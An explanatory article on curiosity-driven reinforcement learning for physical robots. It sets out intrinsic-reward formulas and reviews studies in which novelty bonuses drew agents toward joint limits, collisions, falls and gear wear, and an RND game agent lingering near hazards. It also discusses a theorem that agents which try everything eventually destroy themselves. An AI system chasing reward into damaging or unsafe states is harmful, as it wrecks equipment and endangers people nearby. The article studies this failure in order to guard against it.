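# Curiosity-driven exploration on real robots: wear, damage and unsafe states

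## What is a curiosity bonus, and what can exploration cost a physical robot?

Curiosity-driven exploration is a family of machine learning methods that reward a learner for reaching situations that are new to it or that it failed to predict, whether or not those situations help with a task. This self-generated reward is called a curiosity bonus, though much of the literature calls it "intrinsic reward". Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021) point out in *How to train your robot with deep reinforcement learning* that a large part of the research on the underlying learning methods uses video games and simulators. A bad move there does no physical damage, but a real robot's motors, gears and limbs can wear out and break as it explores, and sometimes a person has to retrieve the whole machine.

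### Why a robot needs a reason to explore

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, explain its parts using the example of a robot arm learning to return a table tennis ball. The state is the information the robot needs to predict what happens next, which here includes the position and speed of the ball and the angles and speeds of the arm's joints. An action is a set of torques (turning forces) for the motors. The reward is a single number at each step, which might depend on successful hits and energy use. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and the robot searches for the policy that collects the most reward in the long run.

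The usual algorithms shift the policy towards whatever earned more reward, so they need some attempts to earn more than others. In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) describes an experiment in which a physical humanoid robot sits in front of two joysticks. A joystick moves a toy crane, which can push a ball that the robot can't reach. If the robot were rewarded only for moving the ball, almost every attempt would earn zero, because most random sequences of motor commands never touch a joystick. Instead, the robot set its own goals and spent its time on those where it was improving fastest. It practised moving its hand, knocked the joystick by accident, practised that, and discovered the crane and then the ball within a few hours.

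A curiosity bonus builds this kind of incentive into the reward. In the general form that Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give, the bonus simply joins the task reward:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \eta \cdot r_{\text{curiosity}}$$

The factor η weights novelty against the task reward, and the designer can shrink it as training goes on. Some systems drop the task reward and run on curiosity alone. Either way, the bonus changes what counts as a good policy, and Caron and colleagues warn that a bonus that never fades can pull the final policy away from the task. The formula also has no term for the robot's condition, so unless the designer adds one, a new state that strips a gear earns the same bonus as an equally new but harmless state.

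### The main bonuses

The oldest idea is to count visits and give a smaller bonus each time, for example $1/N(s,a)$ for the Nth use of action a in state s. A robot with continuous joint angles rarely returns to exactly the same state, so researchers mostly use bonuses computed from a learned model.

Prediction error needs one such model, f, which takes the current state and action and predicts the next state. The bonus is the size of the miss:

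$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = \lVert f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

The known weakness of a prediction-error bonus is that it keeps rewarding random outcomes. A foot that lands on loose gravel slides a little differently every time, so practice never brings the error to zero. Caron and colleagues describe this as confusing epistemic uncertainty, which more data removes, with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data the robot collects.

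Ensemble disagreement uses several models with different starting weights. The agent trains all M of them on its experience and pays itself for the spread of their predictions around the mean prediction:

$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \lVert f_i(s_t, a_t) - \bar f(s_t, a_t) \rVert^2$$

With enough data, the models converge on predicting the same average outcome for the gravel, and the bonus there disappears. The formula also doesn't use $s_{t+1}$, the observed next state, so a robot can compute the bonus for an action before taking it and plan to obtain that bonus.

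Random network distillation (RND) predicts no motion at all. One network, g, has random weights that never change. A second network, ĝ, learns to copy its output on the states the robot has visited, and the bonus is the copying error:

$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = \lVert \hat g(s_{t+1}) - g(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The copy's error is low in familiar states and high in unfamiliar ones, so it roughly measures novelty and takes little compute.

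Learning progress pays for improvement. If $e_t$ is the average prediction error in some activity over the last few attempts, and $e_{t-k}$ is the same average k attempts earlier, then

$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = e_{t-k} - e_t$$

The gravel earns nothing here, since the error does not fall, and neither does a movement the robot has already mastered. Oudeyer's humanoid followed a version of this rule, with progress towards its own goals in place of prediction error. Information gain is the probabilistic relative. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the parameters θ of its model, and the bonus is the drop in entropy H (the spread of that distribution) when a new observation joins the data D:

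$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = H[p(\theta \mid D)] - H[p(\theta \mid D, s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]$$

Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses of this type converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the dynamics and rewards of its environment. The proof does not cover how much damage a robot may sustain before then.

Skill discovery asks for variety. At the start of each attempt the agent draws a label z at random. A second network, q, then tries to guess the label from the states the robot passes through, and the agent earns more the easier it makes the guess:

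$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = \log q(z \mid s_t) - \log p(z)$$

One label might come to mean walking left, and another turning on the spot. All versions of the objective train the robot to produce behaviours that an observer could tell apart.

### Directed and undirected exploration

Robots explored long before they had curiosity bonuses, mostly by adding randomness to their actions. The standard terms "undirected" and "directed" exploration go back to *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun, 1992). Undirected exploration picks exploratory actions at random, without using what the agent has already seen. Directed exploration, which includes every bonus described above, uses that knowledge to steer the agent towards states and actions that it has rarely tried or that are expected to be informative.

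Much of the evidence on damage comes from undirected exploration, so its common forms are worth knowing. With ε-greedy exploration the agent takes the action it currently rates best, except that with a small probability ε it takes any action at all. Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, used ε = 0.05 in a simulation of Leo, a two-legged walking robot at Delft University of Technology. Leo's controller decides about thirty times a second, which works out at one or two random actions every second. Each action sets a motor voltage between −10.7 and +10.7 volts, so a random choice can throw a motor from full power forwards to full power backwards within a thirtieth of a second. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise is smoother. Each new disturbance starts from the last one, drifts back towards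 an average μ, and picks up a little fresh randomness g:

$$n_k = n_{k-1} + \theta(\mu - n_{k-1}) + \sigma g_k$$

(Here θ is the strength of the drift, unrelated to the model parameters above.)

Thrun and Moller remarked in the early 1990s that a child exploring at random would burn itself again and again. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) raise the same concern about robots in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, since a robot exploring at random may repeat the same unsafe action many times. Both treat directed exploration as the better approach. Their argument is convincing about wasted repetition but less so about damage, because a curiosity bonus may reward a robot that has just damaged itself for trying a slightly different harmful action.

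Random noise and curiosity also load a machine differently. Noise shakes the joints wherever the robot happens to be, and usually stops when training ends. In the coloured-noise method of *Fade to... Red?* (2026), for example, the final policy is the noise-free average. A curiosity bonus affects where the robot goes and can lead it to seek out the edges of its range, perhaps in quite smooth movements. A wear figure from a robot with random noise therefore does not transfer directly to a robot with a curiosity bonus. In practice, a policy trained with a curiosity bonus may also draw its actions from a probability distribution, which shakes the joints as well.

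### Joints, gearboxes and backlash

A small electric motor spins fast but produces little torque, or turning force. A gearbox between the motor and the joint reduces the speed and increases the torque, and every load on the joint passes through its teeth. Each joint also has limits, the angles beyond which it cannot turn because a mechanical stop, a cable or another part of the body is in the way. If a motor keeps pushing against a stop, it cannot turn, so its current and temperature rise while the gear teeth remain under strain.

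Gear teeth need a little room between them or they would jam. This play is backlash. As long as the torque keeps its direction, the same tooth faces stay pressed together. When it reverses, the driving tooth crosses the gap and strikes the opposite face. Koryakovskiy and colleagues call each such strike a re-engagement, and they count them because of fatigue: a load far too small to break a tooth once can break it after enough repetitions. For strike number k they estimate from the torque how many load cycles of that size, $N_k$, the gear could withstand. Then they add up the fractions of its life used so far, shared over the 45 teeth of the last gear in Leo's gearbox:

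$$J = \sum_k \frac{1}{45\,N_k}$$

In this model, the gear fails when J reaches 1, and the running time until then is the predicted mean time between failures (MTBF). J includes only torque reversals and leaves out falls and the impact of the feet on the floor.

### Four kinds of cost

Wear is the gradual loss of a part's life through repeated load. Leo's last gear is vulnerable because it is made of aluminium. No single reversal does visible harm, but the damage adds up until the gear needs replacing. Kober and colleagues note that repairs take labour and long waiting periods as well as money.

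Acute damage comes from a single event. When Leo falls, the impact affects the whole structure and can break any part of it. Counting falls is the usual way to track this damage, but it is a rough measure. Koryakovskiy and colleagues acknowledge that the harm depends on the surroundings, the robot's padding and how hard it lands, so a hundred soft falls may do less damage than one bad fall.

An unsafe state is one in which damage is occurring or can no longer be avoided. A biped that has tipped too far to catch itself is in an unsafe state even before it hits the ground. An irreversible state is one the robot cannot leave by its own actions, and it may involve no damage. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) gives the example of a stranded mobile manipulator, an arm on a moving base. Whether a state is irreversible depends on the robot's body. Leo has a shoulder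 motor so that it can stand up after a fall, according to *Constructing Parsimonious Analytic Models for Dynamic Systems via Symbolic Regression* (2019). Without that motor, the same fallen pose would be irreversible, because Leo would need a person to pick it up.

Exploration also takes human time. Most learning algorithms assume that the robot makes an attempt, returns to a starting state and tries again, and somebody has to provide this reset. For an arm on a bench, the reset can often be automated. Ibarz and colleagues describe a physical PR2, a two-armed robot, that learned to put a block into a shape-sorting cube while its left arm held the cube and moved it between attempts. In another set-up, the robot worked over a bin whose tilted edges kept objects from falling out, so nobody had to attend. They report that image-based tasks like the PR2's usually took a few hundred trials, or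 two to three hours including resets. If a person had to spend one minute on each reset, three hundred trials would add five hours of work. Resets are harder to automate for a legged robot, which may walk across the room and has no second arm to bring it back.

One bad step can cause several of these problems at once. For example, a robot might fall down a stairwell, crack a leg and be stuck there until someone retrieves it.

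### Why none of this shows in simulation

A simulator computes motion from equations, so its gears do not fatigue and its legs do not crack unless a programmer has written that in. Resetting it only requires overwriting some numbers, whereas Kober and colleagues note that their real table tennis robot cannot be returned to exactly the same initial state. Easy resets and unbreakable parts also affect which algorithms look good. Koryakovskiy and colleagues cite simulated control tasks that took up to 2.5 million steps to learn, which would be about 23 hours of uninterrupted movement at the rate Leo makes decisions. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Raffin, Kober and Stulp, 2020) reports that fresh random noise at every step is often very successful in simulation but makes real robots move in jerks, explore poorly and sometimes damage themselves.

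The Leo study gives an idea of how much damage can go unnoticed. Koryakovskiy and colleagues ran it in simulation because trials on the real robot would have meant continuing damage, and they added the fatigue count J to the simulator. None of their nine methods used a curiosity bonus. The simulated robot's average number of falls while learning to walk ranged from 1,984 to 15,919, depending on the method. Six of the methods used up about 50 to 79 gear lifetimes. The simulated Leo kept walking throughout, and without the extra counters the results would have shown only a learning curve.

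Writing a cost into the training is possible, then, but somebody has to choose the formula, and the formula may track something else. *SATA* (2025), a method for training legged robots that control torque directly, gives each motor a fatigue variable ζ, meant to keep motors from long spells of high load and excessive wear. *GPO* (2026), a later method for four- and six-legged robots, adopts it in this form:

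$$\zeta_t = (\zeta_{t-1} + |\tau| \cdot dt) \cdot \gamma, \qquad \gamma = 0.95$$

Here τ is the torque and dt is the length of a control step. Because of the factor 0.95, a motor at rest loses more than half of its recorded fatigue within fourteen steps. This describes recent effort, or heat that dissipates, reasonably well. But gear teeth do not recover from wear, so ζ could be close to zero even when a gear is about to fail.

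## Why would seeking novelty lead a robot to joint limits, collisions and falls?

A curiosity bonus can lead a robot to its joint limits and into collisions and falls because much of what is unfamiliar or hard to predict about its own body happens at the limits of its movement and at the moment of contact.

### Unfamiliar states lie at the edges

If a joint starts in the middle of its range, with a limit 30 steps away on either side, a robot that moves it one step left or right at random needs 900 steps on average to reach a limit, because most of the moves cancel out. A bonus for rarely visited angles gives the robot a reason to keep going in one direction, so it can reach a limit in 30 steps. The angles next to the limit are also the last to become familiar, so a count-based or RND bonus stays higher there than in the middle.

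The more joints a robot has, the larger the share of its poses that put at least one joint near a limit. Suppose an arm has seven joints, and a joint counts as near a limit when it is in the outermost 5% of its range at either end. Any one joint is near a limit in a tenth of the arm's poses, but at least one of the seven is near a limit in 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, of them. A novelty bonus roughly encourages a robot to visit every pose equally often, and a robot that did so would spend more than half its time with some joint near a limit.

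Curiosity can also push a robot toward the extremes of its action range. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on curiosity alone, using camera images. They found that a plain bonus for prediction error favours large actions, because they change the image more and so leave more room for error. In their sample runs, the arm moved more forcefully and less smoothly with this bonus than with one for unfamiliar images only. Rewarding only error above the level expected in that situation made the motion smoother again. They did not measure torque or jerk, so the size of the effect on a real gearbox is unknown.

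### Contact is hard to predict

While a joint moves freely, a small change in torque makes a small change in motion. When it hits something, its velocity drops or reverses almost instantly. Neural networks predict this sudden change poorly because they tend to fit the smoothest curve through their data. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (2021) illustrates the problem with a one-dimensional toy system rather than a robot. Raising the stiffness from 100 to 2,500 increased the learned model's error by 413% and the variance between models by 309%. The larger error would raise a curiosity bonus based on prediction error, and the larger variance would raise one based on ensemble disagreement.

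Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, note that prediction error is high where the agent has spent little time and where the dynamics are complex. Both conditions hold when a robot first reaches a joint limit, so prediction error is high there.

Some of the difficulty of predicting contact comes from the model rather than the contact itself. *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) built the structure of contact into its model, which could then predict realistic impacts after training on 60 seconds of real-world data. A robot with a model like that would soon earn no bonus for hitting a mechanical stop that behaves the same way every time.

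Curiosity does not always lead a robot to make contact, though. In *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated gripper a disagreement bonus and one object to play with. The gripper rarely engaged with the object unless the bonus included disagreement about the touch readings. The researchers point out that erratic movements in empty space can also earn such a bonus.

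*Is Curiosity All You Need?* (Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite. A simulated arm with an ordinary prediction-error bonus very quickly began pushing two cubes around. The results probably differ because the models had to predict different things. In this second experiment, 48 of the 72 numbers describing the state were about the cubes, so moving one had a large effect on the prediction error.

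The gripper result is therefore weak evidence that curiosity won't drive a robot to its joint limits. An object is a small target that the robot may never find, but every limited joint has a stop at each end of its travel, and the state usually includes the joint angles. Curiosity has led a physical iCub, a child-sized humanoid, to its own constraints.

People seem to find similar events interesting. In *Measuring and Modeling Physical Intrinsic Motivation*, Martinez, Binder and colleagues (2023) asked 1,800 participants to rate how interesting they found simulated videos of objects dropping, rolling and colliding. A model's prediction error was the best single predictor of the ratings, and adding the number of collisions improved the prediction most.

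### One joint at its stop

A small example shows how the bonuses differ. A robot has learned from free motion that a certain command turns a joint by 0.05 rad (about three degrees). In free motion the outcome typically varies by 0.01 rad, so the squared error is about 0.01² = 0.0001. The joint then reaches its end stop. The model still predicts a step of 0.05 rad, but the joint does not move, and the squared error is

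$$(0.05 - 0)^2 = 0.0025$$

This is 25 times the bonus for ordinary motion, and it would be five times without the squaring. The robot has found the action that gives it the largest bonus, which is pushing against the stop.

If the stop is predictable, the bonus shrinks as the model learns. Suppose each round of training halves its prediction error, from 0.05 rad to 0.025, then 0.0125, then 0.00625. After three rounds the squared error is about 0.00004, less than in free motion, so pushing against the stop now gives a smaller bonus than moving freely.

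Suppose that the joint sometimes bounces. Half the time it stays at the stop, and half the time it springs back by 0.06 rad, with no pattern that the model can learn. At first the average squared error is even higher, at 0.0073. The model's best prediction is the average, a rebound of 0.03 rad, which is wrong by 0.03 rad every time. The bonus therefore settles at 0.0009, nine times its level in free motion, and stays there for as long as the robot keeps hitting the stop.

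With ensemble disagreement, by contrast, the bonus at the stop may be close to zero before the first strike, because models trained only on free motion may all predict 0.05 rad there. After a few strikes, some models have adjusted and others have not. If one predicts 0.05 rad and another predicts zero, their variance is 0.025² = 0.000625, and the bonus now rewards the robot for returning. With enough data, the models agree again at both kinds of stop, as they do on loose gravel.

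A learning-progress reward equals the fall in the model's error. The regular stop yields a total reward of roughly 0.0025 as the model's predictions improve. The irregular one yields 0.0064, as the error falls from 0.0073 to 0.0009. After that, neither stop yields any reward.

| Bonus | While the model is learning | Regular stop, once learned | Irregular stop, once learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | High | No more than in free motion | Nine times free motion, indefinitely |
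| Ensemble disagreement | Low before the first strike, then higher | Near zero | Near zero |
| Learning progress | Positive while the error falls | Zero | Zero |

All three bonuses can therefore reward the robot for a while for hitting the stop, but only prediction error keeps doing so indefinitely. How long the temporary reward lasts depends on how quickly the model learns, and the toy system above suggests that stiff contact is slow to learn. The choice of sensor also matters, because a stop that produces regular angle readings may produce irregular force readings. *ContactExplorer* (2026), a method for robot hands, avoids novelty bonuses based on force because force readings spike and jump at contact.

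### The bonus does not subtract harm

The bonus does not favour gentle contact over violent contact. *PlayPolicy* (2026), which trains robot hands from human play instead, argues that prediction error and RND do not steer a robot towards the safe contact with objects that skilled handling requires. In the one-joint example, a slow press and a hard slam earn the same bonus if the model is equally wrong about both. A slam usually earns more, because the model expected a larger movement. Impact forces need to be measured separately.

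Skill discovery can also reward falling. Falling forwards and falling backwards are easy to tell apart, so an objective that rewards distinguishable behaviours can count them as two good skills. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, warn that skill discovery may teach an agent to trip and roll, or to walk into pitfalls. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), which carries out skill discovery in the real world, treats falling as a skill that can damage the robot and adds a hand-defined set of safe states.

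Damage may even create novelty, though this is an inference, not a measured result. Suppose wear adds 0.02 rad of backlash to the joint in the example, so that after each reversal it turns by 0.03 rad where the model predicts 0.05. The squared error is 0.0004, four times the normal level, so the robot gets a larger bonus for reversing the joint, which is the movement that caused the wear. Gear teeth wear slowly, so a model that keeps training would probably keep up and the extra bonus would stay small. A sudden change, such as a chipped tooth or a loose screw, would increase the bonus much more, and a loose part that rattles irregularly could keep a prediction-error bonus high.

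### Would a curious robot get bored of falling?

Seeking novelty can also give a robot a reason to avoid falling. A robot lying on the floor soon runs out of new things to observe, while a standing robot can still walk, turn and reach. If the learner looks far enough ahead, it should prefer to stay on its feet.

How far ahead it looks depends on the discount factor γ, a number below 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. If standing and moving earns a bonus b at every step, its total value is

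$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose a fall earns a single bonus of 25b and nothing afterwards, where b is the bonus for each step spent upright. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying upright is worth 10b, so the robot gets more discounted reward by falling. Raising γ to 0.99 makes staying upright worth 100b, which is more than the fall earns. The comparison can also change during training, because b shrinks as the robot masters what it can do upright, and the bonus for falling shrinks as falls become familiar.

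Burda and colleagues found evidence for this kind of caution in video games. They trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. Most set-ups signal the end of a game, and the agent counts no reward after that point. An agent with positive rewards can learn to survive from this signal alone, so they removed it. Death then just returned the agent to the start of the game, and the agent had reason to avoid it only if what followed was boring. The agents did avoid dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated the longer the agent survives, and losing its last life brings back the familiar full wall.

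A fall may deter a curious robot less than losing a game deters the *Breakout* agent. The agent needs a long run of successful hits to get back to an interesting pattern of bricks, but a robot that someone quickly stands up again can return to most of its interesting movements within seconds.

The best-known robot example comes from Groth and colleagues at DeepMind, whose method is called SelMo. Besides the arm, they trained a simulated OP3, a small humanoid with 20 joints, for 100,000 episodes (attempts) of up to ten seconds each. Its only reward was a squared prediction error, which they scaled and passed through a function that stops it growing without limit:

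$$r = \tanh\left(\eta_r \,(f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1})^2\right)$$

The humanoid spent roughly the first 2,000 episodes learning to balance. It then stumbled forwards and backwards, and after about 30,000 episodes it began swinging its arms to take bigger steps. At nearly 40,000 episodes, it balanced on one foot with the other leg stretched out. Around the same time, it learned to catch itself when falling backwards, which led to sitting down. Later it made quick turns and backward leaps. DeepMind's web article *Is Curiosity All You Need?* explains that the behaviour kept changing because repeating a movement makes it predictable, so its reward shrinks and the policy moves on to other movements.

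The list is impressive for a robot with no task, but it is weaker evidence about falling than it looks. The simulation ended an episode whenever the robot's hip tilted more than 15° from upright, so the humanoid could never fall over. When an episode ended early, the robot also lost all the reward it could have earned in the remaining seconds. Burda and colleagues removed this signal because it teaches survival by itself. Groth and colleagues acknowledge this effect and attribute the humanoid's early learning of balance to the early endings. Their experiment shows that curiosity combined with a tilt limit can produce careful, varied movement, but not whether a curious humanoid would stay upright if it were free to fall.

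A novelty-seeking agent may stay close to danger even if it avoids dying. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes an agent in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* that had collected all the points it could reliably get. It then jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates and got on and off disappearing bridges. The paper's tentative explanation is that dangerous states are hard to reach, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and keep earning a novelty bonus. A physical robot that behaved this way might teeter at the top of a staircase, where a slightly worn gear or a slippery floor could make it fall.

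### The lesson comes after the falls

Even where boredom does protect a robot, the protection has to be learned. At the start, the robot has no data showing that lying on the floor is dull, and a fall is as unfamiliar as anything else it could do. It may also have to learn about each new kind of fall separately, since learning not to tip forwards on a flat floor does not necessarily teach it anything about stepping backwards off a kerb.

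In a game, learning this way damages nothing. On hardware, a person or a harness would have to catch the robot repeatedly during SelMo's first 2,000 episodes, before it learned to balance. A fall that broke a leg would end the training before falling stopped being novel.

A novelty bonus that fades with familiarity does not protect a robot against wear. A fallen robot stops receiving the bonus, but a robot with a half-worn gear moves much as it did before and keeps receiving it. The learner has no signal of wear to avoid unless the state includes the gear's condition. Staying upright can even increase wear, because a robot that never falls spends more time moving and reversing its joints.

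### A theorem about agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about exploration and danger. It concerns agents that explore enough to guarantee that they eventually act as well as possible. Let $V^\pi_\nu$ be the future reward that an agent with policy π can expect in environment ν, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^*_\nu$ be the most that any policy could expect. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

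$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Here $h_{<t}$ is everything the agent has done and observed before step t. The comparison starts from the agent's present situation, so an agent that has wrecked itself still counts as optimal if nothing it could do now would help.

The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, called "No Heaven": the agent never reaches a point where near-maximal reward is guaranteed forever. Under that assumption, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. "Inaccessible" means roughly that, from some time on, nothing the agent can do has a real chance of causing the event. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so (incapacitation).

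The proof has two steps. Suppose the agent tries some course of action a certain number of times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps coming up. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which one more attempt would bring maximal reward for ever. An agent that refuses the attempt is not optimal in that environment, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything infinitely often. The second step is arithmetic. If some course of action destroys the agent with probability of at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

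$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

which shrinks to zero. With ε at 1%, 300 attempts leave about a 5% chance of survival.

The theorem can apply even to an agent whose curiosity fades. Inq, for example, explores to gain information, and its probability of exploring falls to zero over time, but it still tries everything infinitely often, at longer and longer intervals. By contrast, AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis, may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

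The theorem does not apply directly to real curiosity-driven robots, because they run on neural networks for a finite time and nobody has shown that they would become optimal in every computable environment. It also gives no timescale, so a robot might finish its training and its working life long before the danger becomes likely. And incapacitation can be a good thing. A robot with motors too weak to strip its own gears, for example, cannot destroy itself that way. Cohen and colleagues similarly concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated just because it cannot destroy itself.

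The theorem is more useful as a warning about other guarantees. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state back to any other, so that every mistake is reversible. That assumption fails when a robot snaps a leg, and formal work on recoverability tries to do without it. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploratory actions to a mentor, possibly a person. They prove that in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and relies on the mentor less and less. Its safety depends on the mentor already knowing which movements would break the robot.

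## What have curious agents done on physical robots?

Curious agents have controlled a humanoid, a robot dog and several robot arms. On the humanoid, the agent kept returning to movements that the robot's own body blocked. In nearly every case, though, the designers had removed the most dangerous movements or put a protective system between the agent and the motors.

### The iCub and its protective controller

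Frank, Leitner and colleagues (2014) give the fullest account in *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids*. They gave a curious agent control of an iCub's arms and torso. The cables that move the iCub's shoulder joints are too short for some combinations of shoulder angles, and the researchers warn that a controller that ignores this "can and will break the iCub's cables".

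For this reason the agent never commanded the motors directly. It chose a target pose, and a low-level controller called MoBeE (the Modular Behavioral Environment) moved the robot towards it according to

$$M\ddot q + C\dot q + K(q - q^*) = \sum_i f_i$$

Here q is the list of joint angles, q* is the target pose, and M, C and K set the mass, damping and spring stiffness. When the right-hand side is zero, the joints move as if damped springs were pulling them towards q*. The repulsive forces fᵢ on the right come from a geometric model of the robot, which MoBeE constantly updates from the motors' position sensors. If the model gets too close to a joint limit, a cable limit or a collision, MoBeE adds a force pointing away from it. These forces exist only in the calculation, so they can turn the arm back before anything touches.

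Once the robot comes to rest, the first two terms vanish and the pose is

$$q = q^* + K^{-1}\sum_i f_i$$

As a made-up example, suppose the agent commands a single joint to move to 1.0 rad. With a stiffness of 10 and a repulsive force of −3, the joint stops at 0.7 rad instead. The curiosity bonus responded to mismatches like this one between the commanded pose and the actual pose.

In the first experiment, the agent controlled three shoulder joints and the elbow of one arm. Frank and colleagues allowed each joint three target angles, at 25%, 50% and 75% of its range, which gives 3⁴ = 81 poses. The agent's state was the pose closest to the arm's actual one. From each state it could aim for 16 neighbouring poses, so it had 81 × 16 = 1,296 combinations of state and action to try. None of the targets was in the outer quarter of a joint's range, so the agent could not direct a joint to its end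 stop. But the cable limits depend on combinations of angles, and some of the agent's movements ran into them.

The bonus was a form of information gain. For each action, the agent counted where the arm had ended up and turned the counts into probabilities. If T is the set of probabilities before a new attempt and P the set after it, the bonus is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

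$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = \sum_j P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{T_j}$$

Every action started with a bonus of 0.0589. The size of the bonus on the third attempt depended on what had happened:

| Outcome of the first three attempts | Bonus on the third |
|---|---|
| The arm reached the target each time | 0.0052 |
| The arm ended in the same wrong pose each time | 0.0103 |
| The arm ended in a different wrong pose each time | 0.0283 |

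A blocked movement therefore kept about twice the bonus of a free one, and a movement blocked in unpredictable ways kept more than five times as much. All three bonuses shrink with further attempts. The agent planned with a discount factor of 0.9 and always took the action with the highest expected total bonus.

### What the iCub did near its limits

The one-arm experiment ran for about 12 hours. Over 4,000 movements, the curious agent spread its attempts more evenly than an agent that chose at random or one that always picked the least-tried action available. But it tried the few actions that ran the arm into the shoulder's cable limits far more often than the rest.

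The iCub attempted blocked movements more often because its reward for them faded more slowly than its reward for other movements. Frank and colleagues describe this as the robot showing interest in its physical constraints.

Some of the blocked movements were also irregular. The arm sometimes reached its target and sometimes ended up in another pose, even though the surroundings and the control code stayed the same. Frank and colleagues attribute this to the mechanics or built-in control systems of the robot, which is light and cable-driven. This behavior is roughly similar to the earlier example of a joint that sometimes bounces off its stop, but on real hardware.

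The second experiment lasted about 50 hours and used 12 joints in both arms and the torso. With three angles per joint, a single agent would have had 531,441 possible poses, far too many to try on a real robot. Frank and colleagues instead used three agents, one for each arm and one for the torso, and gave them no information about each other. They also placed the iCub in front of a work table.

With the torso upright, each arm could reach all of its poses. When the torso leaned forward, the table blocked the lower poses. The arm agents could not detect that the torso had moved, so the same action seemed to succeed sometimes and fail at other times, which kept its bonus high. After 18,000 movements, the most frequent actions were lowering the arms and leaning forward. The robot alternated between exploring generally, exploring the limits of its arms and exploring the table.

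Frank and colleagues describe the iCub as touching the table, but it is unclear how much real contact there was. MoBeE's force fields pushed the hands away from the surface, so at least some of the contact may have been with the virtual field and not the wood. According to a photo caption, the hand or elbow was within 2 cm of the table in the low poses. The article gives no measured contact forces.

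MoBeE complicates the shoulder result in the same way. The experiment is good evidence that a curiosity bonus can lead a physical robot to its limits repeatedly. It is much weaker evidence about how much harm this would do, because MoBeE turned the arm back before a cable came under strain. Frank and colleagues mention no broken cables in either run.

From these visits, the agent also learned which movements fail. A planner can use that knowledge once a task reward replaces the curiosity bonus, and Frank and colleagues expect it to avoid the unpredictable regions that attracted the curious agent.

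### A robot dog and a block-stacking arm

Earlier curious robots had much less freedom of movement. Frank and colleagues list SAIL, a robot that turned its head back and forth, and a LEGO arm with one joint. They note that every earlier system they knew of relied on ready-made movements, a coarse set of motor commands or a very simple robot.

*The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) used an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's playmat with one toy to bite and another to bash. The robot had three ready-made behaviours: turning its head, bashing with a leg, and crouching to bite. The agent set five numbers: two head angles, the strength and angle of the bash, and the depth of the crouch. Each action took about a second.

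Oudeyer and colleagues gave their robot a bonus for learning progress, measured as a fall in its prediction errors. If the robot had compared its latest errors with those just before them, whatever it was doing, it could have earned a bonus by alternating between something unpredictable and something easy, since its error would fall each time it switched to the easy one. This matters for wear because the robot could, for example, repeatedly knock a joint against an irregular stop and then move it freely. To prevent this, the robot compared errors only between similar situations. It sorted its experience into regions, split a region in two when it held more than 50 examples, and measured progress within each one.

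The AIBO began with random movements and then spent a while mostly looking around. Next it bashed and bit without aiming at anything, and later it aimed these movements at the toys. Eventually it often bit the toy it could bite and bashed the one it could bash, at times 30 times as often as it would have by choosing actions at random.

The AIBO chose some of its actions at random rather than by curiosity. Oudeyer and colleagues give 20% as the typical random share, while Frank and colleagues, citing a 2007 article on the system, give 30%. Any wear on the robot's legs would therefore have come from both curiosity-driven and random actions.

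Ready-made behaviours kept the AIBO out of most trouble. It could not choose to walk, so it could not walk off an edge. It also predicted only three yes-or-no sensor readings, which limited what could attract it: whether it saw an object, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was moving in front of it. It would have earned no bonus for straining a leg motor against a stop unless that changed one of these readings. But nothing in the reward discouraged it from choosing the hardest bash available.

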